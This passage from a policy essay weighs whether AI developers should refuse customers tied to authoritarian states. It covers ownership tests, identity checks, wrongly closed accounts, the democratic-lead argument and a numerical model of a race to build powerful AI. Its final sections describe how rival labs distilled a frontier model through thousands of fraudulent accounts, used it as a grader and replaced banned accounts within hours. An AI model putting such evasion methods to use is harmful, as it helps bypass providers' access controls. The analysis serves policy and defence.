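A developer that considered only how a model would be used might sell to the Chinese ministry, for example if its weather office wanted to translate storm warnings. But the developer would have to take the ministry's word for who was using the account. A ministry can lend its access to another part of the state, and no Chinese court or newspaper is likely to expose this, so the other two tests give the safer answer.

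A 40% stake alone doesn't establish whether the Chinese company controls the London start-up. If one British founder holds the other 60%, the founder can outvote the Chinese company on most decisions. If fifty small investors share that 60%, the Chinese company probably runs the start-up. It might also have influence through a veto over the budget, or as the start-up's only large customer. The developer should therefore ask for the shareholder agreement as well as the list of shareholders. If the agreement gives the Chinese company no control, the developer can sell on condition that only the start-up's own staff use the account.

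The Emirati state company passes both formal tests, so the decision depends on the developer's judgement of what the company will do with the model. This use test is hard to rely on alone when the customer may be connected to the security services, as G42 is through its chairman. A developer that sells to such companies needs to know, before it signs, which office will use the model and for what.

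People disagree most sharply about whether to refuse the Singapore subsidiary. Refusal is easier to justify when its parent develops frontier models or supplies the Chinese military than when the parent makes furniture. Anthropic's rule excludes both, which makes it easier to apply but turns away some customers who pose little risk.

### Why China and not the Gulf monarchies

The Decoder described Anthropic's rule as a ban on companies controlled from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. All four countries have authoritarian governments and are adversaries of the United States. Saudi Arabia has the same Freedom House score as China but is an American partner. Critics can fairly object that a list that includes China but not Saudi Arabia follows US foreign policy, whatever the developer says about democracy.

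The objection is especially strong against Anthropic's argument that the Chinese government can compel companies to cooperate, because companies in Dubai are no better protected from official orders than companies in Shenzhen. If the risk of such orders justifies refusing every subsidiary of a Chinese company, it seems to justify refusing G42 too.

Defenders of these lists reply that the danger depends on what a state can do with a model as well as on how it treats its citizens. China has large AI developers that could learn from an American model's answers, and a military that the US might have to fight. The UAE has neither on the same scale, and it relies on American chips, which gives Washington some leverage. In its announcement, Anthropic also gives strategic reasons alongside moral ones, calling China an "adversarial" nation and referring to serving American and allied interests.

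This reply addresses the race between countries, but it doesn't address repression within them. The Saudi police could use a model to find a dissident in Riyadh even though their government buys American chips. The two concerns call for separate lists. A developer could apply an ownership rule to strategic rivals, and refuse or closely examine police, intelligence and interior ministry customers in every country with a repressive government, including American partners. It should also say plainly which list a country is on and why. China might come off the first list if its rivalry with the United States ended, but its police would still belong on the second.

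Refusing everyone in every autocracy would be fully consistent, but it would cut off most of the world's people. Limiting the second list to the parts of the state that carry out repression avoids most of that harm.

### People with the wrong passport

In October 2026 several Russians living abroad complained that Anthropic had closed their accounts just after they uploaded their passports for an identity check. One of them lives in New Zealand on a four-year visa and used Claude partly for work. Anthropic charged him for his subscription two days before blocking him, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026). Russians in Georgia and Armenia described similar problems. Many Russians moved to those countries after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, some because they opposed the invasion.

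Anthropic's published policy restricts access by country and doesn't mention citizenship. The company had not commented on the complaints when Meduza wrote about them, so the reason for the closures is unknown. One possible reason is that a passport proves citizenship, while the policy depends on where someone lives. A Russian without a residence permit may have no easy way to prove that he lives in Tbilisi. This wouldn't explain the case of the man in New Zealand if he had been able to show his visa.

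Some users with Chinese passports kept their accounts after the check, but one said that Anthropic approved him on 31 October and closed his account after a second review on 12 November, according to EconoTimes. These are individual posts by people with a grievance, but they are enough to show that some checks went badly for people who say they followed the rules. Anthropic has published no totals, so it is unclear how often this happens.

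The cases strengthen the objection that ownership and nationality tests punish people for their governments. Ownership tests have a good defence, because a state can give orders to a parent company and the parent can give orders to its subsidiary. The developer is responding to that chain of command and is not judging the staff, although they do lose a useful tool at work.

Nationality tests are much harder to defend, because they would exclude very many harmless people for a small gain in security. Supporters could point out that China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges citizens as well as organisations to support intelligence work, and that officials can pressure a student's family at home. But a student with a chatbot subscription has very little to hand over that an intelligence service couldn't get by paying for a subscription through someone else. A developer does better to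 judge individuals by where they live and what they do.

Governments may make that choice for developers. Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told Fortune (2026) that the June directive was the first government order requiring a developer to restrict a model by nationality.

### When a democracy slides towards autocracy

In 2020 V-Dem classified Hungary as an electoral autocracy, the first European Union member in that category. A developer that refused every autocracy would have had to cut off Hungarian hospitals and universities along with the security services. Ignoring such changes, however, could leave a developer helping a government entrench itself under a contract signed when the country was more democratic.

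Democracy scores alone are a poor trigger for this decision. They come out once a year and describe the year before, so an interior ministry might use a model for many months before a score reflected what was happening. A small change in a score, which may be within its margin of error, is also a weak reason to cut off a whole country.

Specific events are more useful, especially those that affect courts and the press, which are most likely to expose misuse of a model. If a government dismisses its senior judges or shuts down the main opposition newspaper, a developer could stop taking new work from the police, the intelligence services and the election authorities, and review what they already use. It could leave hospitals and private customers alone. After a coup, it could suspend all state accounts at once and identify the harmless ones later.

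The developer should write these triggers down in advance and put a right to suspend service into its contracts. Otherwise it will have to decide during a crisis, with revenue at stake and perhaps its own government pressing it to continue or suspend service. Publishing the criteria and letting outsiders judge whether a country has met them would also help. Few people would trust a company to decide in private which governments are still democratic, and a government that restores its courts should know how to regain access.

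An American developer's most awkward case is the United States, which V-Dem moved down a category in its 2026 report. The US government can order the developer to switch off a model or damage its business in other ways, so the developer can't treat it like a foreign customer. The developer can still refuse particular uses, and will be in a stronger position if it has held foreign governments to the same limits.

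### Checking customers

Anthropic began checking the identity of some users in April 2026. Under its *Identity verification on Claude*, a user may have to show a physical, government-issued photo ID and take a live selfie. Anthropic says it does this to prevent abuse, enforce its policies and meet legal obligations. Access from an unsupported country or unauthorised resale of accounts can lead to a check.

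According to Techzine, the identity policy covers consumers but not business customers on the Team, Enterprise and API plans. That is odd, because the ownership rule is aimed at companies. A passport is the wrong evidence for a company anyway, since the seller needs to know its ultimate parent and large shareholders. The seller should also have the customer sign a statement of its ownership that gives grounds for ending the contract if it proves false. It has to repeat the check too, because a start-up that is 40% Chinese-owned this year may be 60% Chinese-owned after its next funding round.

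Even a fairly accurate check can produce mostly wrong refusals when few customers are ineligible. Suppose a developer has a million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to people or companies it means to refuse, and its check flags 90% of those accounts and 1% of the rest. It will flag 900 accounts correctly and 9,990 wrongly, so about eleven in every twelve flagged accounts will belong to eligible customers. A less sensitive check would wrongly flag fewer customers but let more ineligible ones through.

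The usual remedy is to treat a flag as a reason for a closer look and to offer a proper appeal. Anthropic told the user in Georgia that its staff had reviewed the automated signals before it closed his account, but it didn't tell him which rule he had broken, which made any mistake hard to correct. *Claude封号简史*, a short history of Claude account bans on the Chinese technology site TMTPost, describes another error. A user in mainland China, who knew he was outside Anthropic's service area, lost his account because the system had classified him as under 18, not because of his location.

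Monitoring can find customers who pass the first check if the developer compares many accounts. The accounts that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba averaged about 1,150 exchanges each. A busy programmer could easily reach that number, so a reviewer looking at one account might see nothing unusual. The reviewer can see the pattern only by comparing thousands of accounts and finding similar requests or other shared features.

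Sellers can also help one another. A customer that OpenAI removes can apply to Google the next day, and cloud companies that resell a model may know more about the buyer than the model's developer does. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have already proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, so competitors can evidently work together on security. Sharing information about customers is more delicate because it can violate privacy, and one company's error could shut an innocent customer out of every leading model. It would be sensible for sellers to share evidence of serious abuse and each decide for themselves whether to refuse the customer.

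### Signs that a refusal is leaking

In July 2026, *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) described how Anthropic had stepped up its detection work after reports that companies including Ant Group and ByteDance were still using Claude indirectly. Anthropic has since acknowledged in the prospectus for its planned stock market listing that its compliance measures had not always been effective and that outsiders had circumvented its controls, according to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026).

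Customers whom Anthropic identified as violating its usage policies or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to an amended version of the prospectus reported by EconoTimes. Revenue for the period was $33.242 billion, so these customers paid between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. TMTPost infers that Chinese users contributed a large part of this, but Anthropic has published no breakdown, and the total may include violators of many kinds, from fraudsters to unauthorised resellers. Even if only a tenth of the money came from restricted countries, that amount would roughly match the executive's 2025 estimate of what the ownership rule would cost.

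The figure also points to a conflict of interest, because a developer earns money from ineligible customers until it finds them and has to spend money to find them. Outsiders therefore have reason to ask developers to report regularly how many accounts they close under their ownership and location rules, how long those accounts had been open, and how many closures they reverse on appeal.

Outsiders can watch for other signs that a refusal may be failing. If resold access to a model costs barely more in a restricted country than official access does elsewhere, the refusal is probably not making the model hard to get. Other warning signs are a jump in new accounts in a small neighbouring territory just after a cut-off, and job advertisements in which an excluded company asks for experience with the model.

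A refusal can be useful even if some buyers get around it. A company that has to buy indirectly can't count on technical support or guaranteed capacity, and it may lose its accounts in the middle of a project. But a developer that claims to have kept its model out of China should be able to show how much use it has prevented.

Leaks can also harm the seller's other customers. The White House restricted Mythos 5 in June partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to it, according to an anonymous source cited in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access*. If the source is right, one suspected leak helped cause every Mythos 5 customer to lose access to the model for at least two weeks.

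## Does the case for a democratic lead justify refusing?

Anthropic refuses Chinese-controlled customers partly because of the democratic-lead argument, which holds that democracies must stay ahead in AI and that their companies should therefore not strengthen authoritarian rivals. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Powerful AI, meaning systems that outperform human experts at most intellectual work, is at most a few years away.
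2. The country or alliance that leads in powerful AI will gain decisive influence over the rules for AI and over other countries' security.
3. Authoritarian leadership would be much worse than democratic leadership.
4. Democracies can keep a lead for long enough to matter.
5. Refusing to sell frontier models to authoritarian buyers helps them keep it.

A developer needs all five claims to justify a refusal on these grounds. Someone who accepts everything except the claim about sales could support strict chip controls and still let Tencent's accountants use GPT. Someone who accepts only that authoritarian rule is worse might refuse to serve a secret police force for moral reasons, whichever country was ahead.

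### How the argument developed

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an early version of the case for a democratic lead in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He wrote that democracies need to "set the terms by which powerful AI is brought into the world", as quoted in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*. Under his plan, a coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain, build AI quickly, and deny authoritarian states advanced chips and the machines that make them. It would then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they stopped competing with it. So even in this early version, some autocracies would eventually receive AI on the coalition's terms.

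In early 2025, Amodei gave ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about Chinese technology, a second reason for wanting a lead. If the US and China were level, he argued, neither could risk slowing down to make its models safe, but a country two years ahead could spend six months of its lead on safety. He favoured chip controls because they widen the gap without forcing the leader to hurry.

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) explains why he thinks an authoritarian lead would be so much worse. Today's autocrats depend on people to carry out their orders, and there are limits to how inhumane most people are willing to be. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could remove those limits. He also fears a "runaway advantage", because each generation of AI can help design the next.

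That essay says democracies should not sell China chips, chip-making tools or data centres, but it doesn't list model subscriptions. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei had been less worried about Chinese companies renting chips abroad than about their owning them, because the chips' owner can cut off a renter's access instantly. By the same reasoning, hosted access to a model should be one of the safer things to sell, unless the customer can use it to build a better model of its own.

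Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, argues that Chinese developers stay close to the frontier by distilling American models and using them to speed up their own research, as well as by smuggling chips and renting them abroad. It therefore recommends that the US government restrict access to models as well as chips.

### The two scenarios for 2028

The paper describes two scenarios for 2028, when Anthropic expects AI to already be transforming economies and armies. In the first, the US has tightened its chip controls, disrupted distillation and promoted American AI abroad. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. A capability that American developers release in 2028 reaches China only in 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies time to set the rules.

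In the second scenario, Washington leaves the loopholes open. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and the Chinese state puts them to use faster than its rivals do. Huawei and Alibaba run cheap data centres across much of the developing world, and Chinese military hackers have gained access to more of America's critical infrastructure.

The two scenarios differ in chips, distillation, adoption and exports, so a reader can't tell how much of the lead comes from refusing to sell models. They also leave out some plausible futures. The US could build a two-year lead and then waste it in a race among its own companies, or the two countries could stay close in capability and agree on limits because neither expected to win.

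It is also unclear whether a 12-month lead would give a country the decisive influence that the argument assumes. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War, but it offers no such comparison for a one-year gap. A year's lead might let a country find and fix the worst flaws in its own software before its rival could exploit them, but the rival would have the same tool a year later.

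### Selling as a way to lead

OpenAI and Google invoke the same values. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika wrote in a company blog post of February 2025 that "democracies should lead in AI development". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, shares Amodei's view that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing human-level AI first, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the usual name for AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks.)

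But this shared view can also be a reason to sell. In May 2025 OpenAI started OpenAI for Countries, a programme that offers to help governments build data centres and adopt its models. OpenAI presented it as a way to spread "democratic AI", and its first partner was the UAE. By this reasoning, a government that runs its offices on American models has less reason to buy Chinese ones, and American companies earn money they can spend on staying ahead.

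In January, Amodei mocked one version of this reasoning, writing that selling chips to China to spread American technology is like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. Yet in its own paper, Anthropic lists "global distribution" as one of the fronts on which the US and China compete, and asks Washington to promote exports of American AI. The companies agree that the US should sell AI abroad but disagree about which buyers are too dangerous.

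The phrase "democratic AI" blurs that disagreement because it describes where a model comes from and perhaps how its developer trained it. A ministry in Abu Dhabi doesn't become more accountable by using GPT. If selling to autocracies helps democracies, it does so through revenue, market share and the power to cut customers off, and a seller should defend the sales on those grounds.

### Whether China is racing

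Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, thinks the whole debate starts from a misleading story about a contest between the US and China for global dominance. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that this one began largely as a fiction. In his view, Westerners promote the strong version of the story far more than anyone in China does, and the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies. His *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* contrasts those companies' pursuit of superintelligence with a Chinese strategy built around long-term development.

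He also points out that many of the story's promoters stand to benefit from investment and looser regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of his co-authors, describes technology companies promoting it in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. In an essay opposing safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese global dominance the greatest risk of AI. Altman asked the Senate in 2025 for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites as an example of the race framing.

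An interested party can still be right, and Anthropic has used the argument differently from Andreessen. It has campaigned for binding safety rules, and its ownership rule costs it revenue. The danger it describes doesn't require China to be aiming at AGI, because a country can become a dangerous competitor by successfully following an ordinary industrial policy. Anthropic reports in its paper that the Chinese army already buys commercial AI systems, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. By July 2026 the Chinese start-ups Z.ai and Moonshot AI had released models that rivalled American ones, according to The Business Times' *Silicon Valley divided over restricting Chinese AI* (2026).

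Ó hÉigeartaigh's criticism is a stronger objection to a different claim, that China would continue whatever the US did. Amodei wrote in January that if companies in democracies stopped, "authoritarian countries would simply keep going". If Beijing has not yet decided to race, American policy could affect its decision. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) conclude in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence and that the US should avoid provoking it.

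Amodei has since moved part of the way towards his critics. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he proposed slowing the growth of AI capabilities in three steps. In the last step, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he was again ruling out a full stop because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also wanted safety talks with China to go ahead while export controls stayed in place.

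### What the leader would gain

Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, accepts that the US can't simply stop while China continues. But in *The Race to What?* (2026), he asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination. A country also needs factories, energy, engineers, minerals and allies to make use of what its models design, and China is strong in several of these. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that winning the AI race would let a country dominate the losers.

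The early nuclear age partly supports these doubts. The US was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and in 1946 it proposed international control of nuclear technology on terms that suited it. The Soviet Union refused and built its own bomb, so four years of monopoly did not let the US set the rules. Amodei could reply that AI, unlike an atomic bomb, can help design a better version of itself. That difference would matter a great deal if the leader's progress kept accelerating and its rivals could neither steal nor copy the results.

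Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and prominent AI safety campaigner, makes a more radical objection. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he argues that the coalition strategy is fundamentally flawed and against American security interests, whatever one thinks of democracy or China. He disputes the assumption that whoever builds AGI will control it. The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but if nobody knows how to control AGI, the first country to build it loses along with everyone else, and it matters little which country that is.

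If Tegmark is right about control, leading does not bring decisive influence, and a democratic lead is worth much less than it seems. Amodei agrees that the danger is real but thinks a leader can use its head start to reduce it. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, answers that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead allows. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would pause AI research and seek a deal with China. He would resume development only if Beijing refused, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China, so he keeps the democratic lead as a fallback.

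Seeking a decisive lead could also start a war. Unlike missiles, AI capabilities are hard to count, so both sides in a crisis might believe they would win. Rendall and colleagues add that a government might strike early if it feared that the other side would soon be able to find its submarines or block its missiles. Whether AI could do this is disputed, and the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would work even against superintelligence. But the fear alone could be dangerous. Amodei doubts that nuclear deterrence would hold against powerful AI, and Chinese generals who read his essays could take that as a warning about the US.

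### Safety and national advantage

Anthropic argues that advanced AI needs strong safety rules and that the US should stay well ahead of China. Neither claim requires the other, and the Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that combining them undermines both. The more convincingly Anthropic describes frontier models as potential weapons, the more reason Beijing has to treat American developers as part of a national security project. Chinese officials may then see every proposed safety standard as an attempt to hold China back.

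The essay prefers a suggestion by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, that the US use its lead to create an international body that might include China, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. OpenAI has a commercial interest in sounding reasonable to customers everywhere, and it gives up little by proposing this. But a shared body would give the two governments a place to discuss dangerous capabilities before either assumed the worst about the other.

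Anthropic replies that talks with China have the best prospects when the US has a large advantage. This is plausible as far as bargaining power goes, since China would have something to gain from an agreement. But Moscow turned down the American plan when the US had a nuclear monopoly, and the two countries signed their first agreement to limit strategic weapons in 1972, when their arsenals were roughly equal. One precedent can't settle the matter, but it should make Anthropic less confident.

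Chinese critics question Anthropic's motives. Yao Xu and Guo Borui of Fudan University in Shanghai read Amodei's June essay as an attempt to win over investors before a stock market listing and to repair relations with the Trump administration. In *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), they point out that mandatory testing would burden small competitors more than a company that already tests its models. They also note that Amodei would ban the use of fully autonomous weapons inside the US but not against other countries.

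These observations about Anthropic's interests are fair, but they do little to refute the argument's premises. The critics work at a Chinese state university and have their own reasons to welcome fewer controls. Their best evidence is the June directive, issued a day after the date they give for Amodei's essay. Although Anthropic had aligned itself with the national contest against China, the US government still cut off its newest models.

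Chinese Premier Li Qiang warned at a 2025 conference in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. His complaint will appeal to governments that have no frontier developers of their own, and refusals based on nationality make it more persuasive. China's offer of openness also has limits, since it lets anyone download many of its models but censors their output at home.

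An American non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, organised a statement accusing Anthropic of hypocrisy for warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first (The Next Web, "Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO", November 2026). The signatories include Tegmark, the psychologist Steven Pinker and people who want AI to develop faster, so they don't agree on what Anthropic should do instead.

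Amodei published his November essay 12 days later. He wrote that Anthropic's strategy was to adopt careful practices that competitors would copy, and had never been to build safe AI before others could build unsafe AI. That strategy works better for a company that is ahead, but he admitted that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The essay answers part of the charge, but it leaves Anthropic to judge when its own lead does more harm than good. A company could honestly believe in the democratic-lead argument and still use it to excuse decisions it wanted to make for commercial reasons.

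### A numerical model of a race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple mathematical model of a race to develop powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because taking precautions slows development. The team with the highest score builds powerful AI first, and its safety level is the probability that this goes well. If it goes badly, every team gets nothing.

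A team that wins safely gets a payoff of 1. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much it would hate that result. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a catastrophe.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities. The leader's capability is 0.9, the follower's is 0.7, and both have an enmity of 0.8. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, its score is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The follower can overtake it by choosing a safety level just under 0.3, which gives the follower an expected payoff of almost 0.3. Staying behind would give it only 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.1, so it chooses the lower safety level and overtakes the leader.

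To prevent this, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.25. Its score rises to 0.65, and the follower could now win only with a safety level below 0.05. The follower would expect less than 0.05 from winning and 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 from staying behind, so it would gain nothing by overtaking. The leader wins, with a 75% risk of catastrophe.

More generally, the highest safety level the leader can maintain equals its capability advantage divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The table shows the resulting risk of catastrophe.

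| Leader's advantage | Enmity 0.8 | Enmity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87.5% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are only illustrative, because nobody can measure enmity or convert months of lead into units of capability. But the pattern supports Anthropic's claim that close races are bad for safety. With an enmity of 0.8, doubling the advantage from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the risk from 75% to 50%.

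Halving the enmity does just as much good. This complicates the democratic-lead argument, because the more each side dreads the other's victory, the more risk it will take to prevent it. A refusal to sell could even increase the risk. If it raised the leader's advantage from 0.2 to 0.22 but also raised enmity from 0.8 to 0.9, the risk would rise slightly, to about 76%. Whether real refusals increase Beijing's enmity is an open question, but a developer can at least avoid making its refusals more hostile than necessary.

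The model is also hard to apply to the US and China because its result depends on the gap between the leader and its closest rival, and at present both are American. US developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Amodei's November essay, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Refusing to sell to China does nothing to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from pushing each other to rush. Amodei answers that a shared law can bind companies within democracies, whereas no such law binds the US and China. That is a good answer in principle, but Congress hasn't passed such a law.

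In the model, extra teams also make a catastrophe more likely. More surprisingly, teams take greater risks when they know more about one another's capabilities. That result doesn't count against inspections of safety practices, which the model leaves out.

The model also assumes that teams can't make agreements and that the race ends with a single winner, whereas Anthropic's paper describes a contest with no fixed end. It assumes that care always slows a team down, although in practice customers may prefer AI systems that behave reliably. And it treats capabilities as fixed, so no team can gain by buying or copying another's work. The model can therefore show why a lead might be valuable, but not whether refusing a sale would preserve it.

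### How democratic the leaders are

Amodei thinks democracies could misuse AI too. In his January essay, he ranks the threats of a seizure of power through AI, placing the Chinese Communist Party first, democracies with advanced AI second, other non-democratic countries with large data centres third, and AI companies fourth. He supports arming democracies with AI but would forbid them to use it for mass surveillance or propaganda at home.

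An essay in Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, calls this view of international relations "shockingly simplistic" because it divides countries into good democracies and bad autocracies. The essay also objects that Amodei warns about the power of these systems while supplying them to a US military that had just taken part in an invasion. A country with free elections can still do great harm to people abroad, who have no vote in those elections.

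The premise still holds as a comparison between the two leading countries. V-Dem rates the US far above China on its liberal democracy index. When the Commerce Department cut off Anthropic's models in June, members of Congress from both parties demanded an explanation and a customer went to court. A Chinese company would have had no comparable way to resist. But a US official was able to act before any of these checks had an effect, and a government that wanted to misuse AI could act just as fast.

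America's allies had no say in that decision, because the frontier developers are American and subject to American orders. An American lead may well be better for France or Japan than a Chinese one, but calling it a lead for democracies overstates how much control the other democracies have. Amodei's proposed coalition would share chips and coordinate safety rules, which might give them more control.

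Developers are not democratic institutions. Citizens can't vote out Amodei or Altman, and Anthropic's shareholders include MGX, which has ties to the Emirati government. Anthropic does have a Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, which is more than most companies have. Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, doubts that such companies should police themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace.

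Amodei agrees that neither companies nor governments can be trusted with powerful AI on their own. If he is right, a developer that uses the democratic-lead argument to justify turning away Chinese customers should also accept outside checks on itself and on its own government. Otherwise it is asking people to trust whoever runs a few American companies and agencies when powerful AI arrives.

### Which buyers the argument covers

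Even if all five premises are true, they support refusing far fewer customers than the phrase "authoritarian governments" suggests. The case is strongest against Chinese companies that build frontier models, since they could use Claude or GPT to improve their own competing models. It also covers the Chinese state and companies likely to pass their access on to those developers, but not a Chinese furniture maker's subsidiary in Singapore, which contributes almost nothing to China's position in frontier AI.

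Russia and Iran are so far behind that a few subscriptions would not bring them near the frontier. A developer has other good reasons to refuse their governments, including sanctions and the likely military uses.

The Gulf monarchies are a harder case. Amodei regards countries that host large data centres but develop no frontier models as a fundamentally different and lesser risk than China. They could in principle seize a data centre and use the AI running there. That risk justifies caution about placing model weights and very large installations in these countries, but it is a weak reason to refuse a Saudi hospital an account that the seller can close.

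The democratic-lead argument may even favour selling to the Gulf. In Anthropic's bad scenario for 2028, Chinese companies gain influence by supplying cheap models and data centres around the world. A Gulf ministry that American developers turn away could become one of their customers. In his June essay, Amodei would let less democratic countries join the coalition if they met its standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. The UAE and Saudi Arabia would have to change how they treat their critics before joining, though a seller could serve their hospitals in the meantime.

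The case for a democratic lead gives little reason to refuse to sell to the police and interior ministries of the Gulf monarchies, since tracking dissidents doesn't help a country catch up in AI development. A developer has to judge those customers by what they would do with the model.

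## What a sale does to the lead over rivals

The democratic-lead argument supports a refusal only if the refusal helps democracies stay ahead. A sale can speed up a rival because the buyer can distil the model, training its own model on the answers it receives, or its engineers can use the model as an assistant while they build a competing one. However, the seller can spend the revenue on its next model. These effects are tiny for most customers, but they matter when the customer develops frontier models itself. Even then, a refusal achieves little if the customer can get the same help from another company.

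### How long the lead is

On 3 December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best American models on general benchmarks. Raschka (2026) calculated this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* from an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts older and newer models on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and by December Claude Fable 5.2 was at 368.

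The same method gives a lag of only 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot released the model's weights. The lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, so the estimate depends partly on when the researcher measures it. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had been selling hosted access to the model since 23 October. Counting from that date gives 52 days. The October date is better for comparing countries, because China already had the model before outsiders could download it.

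Estimates of the gap are longer for cybersecurity. The research group Epoch AI published one in October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. It reports that the strongest open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

The two kinds of estimate can differ widely even for a single model. Raschka estimates that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. For NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government evaluators tested the same model's hacking skills, including its ability to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top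 American models averaged 76.2%.

The lead also varies between tests of general ability. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train a model, deliberately or not, on questions like those in a public benchmark, which raises its score more than its usefulness. Some skills also spread more slowly than others. Open models were about seven months behind at working out how to assemble IKEA furniture from photos, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. On another index from Artificial Analysis, however, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 in October, ahead of Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (both 53) and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 (58).

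The gap shows no clear trend. Epoch AI put the general gap at three months in October 2025 and at an average of four months between January and May 2026. In cybersecurity, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the gap had narrowed from between six and ten months through most of 2025 to between four and seven months in July 2026.

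These estimates all compare publicly available models. Raschka points out that American developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the real lead longer. But Anthropic reports that Chinese developers have also begun to keep their best models private, which would make it shorter. A lead of roughly three months in general ability and six in hacking is a reasonable working assumption, give or take a few months. No benchmark could detect a change of a few days in the lead, so a seller has to estimate an effect that small from what the customer would gain.

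### Distillation

A developer can collect ordinary text from the internet cheaply, but worked solutions to hard problems are scarce. Experts have to write them, or the developer has to use a lot of computing power to find out which methods succeed. A frontier model can write such a solution for a few cents, so a rival with access to one in effect buys some of the results of the seller's research for the price of the generated text. The rival can send the model a hundred thousand programming problems, keep the answers that pass a test and train its own model to write similar ones. It can also use the seller's model to grade its own model's attempts, so that training rewards the better ones.

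In February 2026 Anthropic reported that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* attributes more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, which concentrated on programming. Moonshot concentrated on reasoning and the use of software tools, and DeepSeek used Claude partly as a grader. One network of resellers ran over 20,000 false accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated ones. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours.

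The seller earns very little from such traffic. Suppose each of the 16 million answers was 2,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process). At $20 per million tokens, the price of Claude Opus 5.5's output in October, all the answers together would cost $640,000. Answers ten times as long would cost $6.4 million. Saving a month of work would be worth more than that to a Chinese developer.

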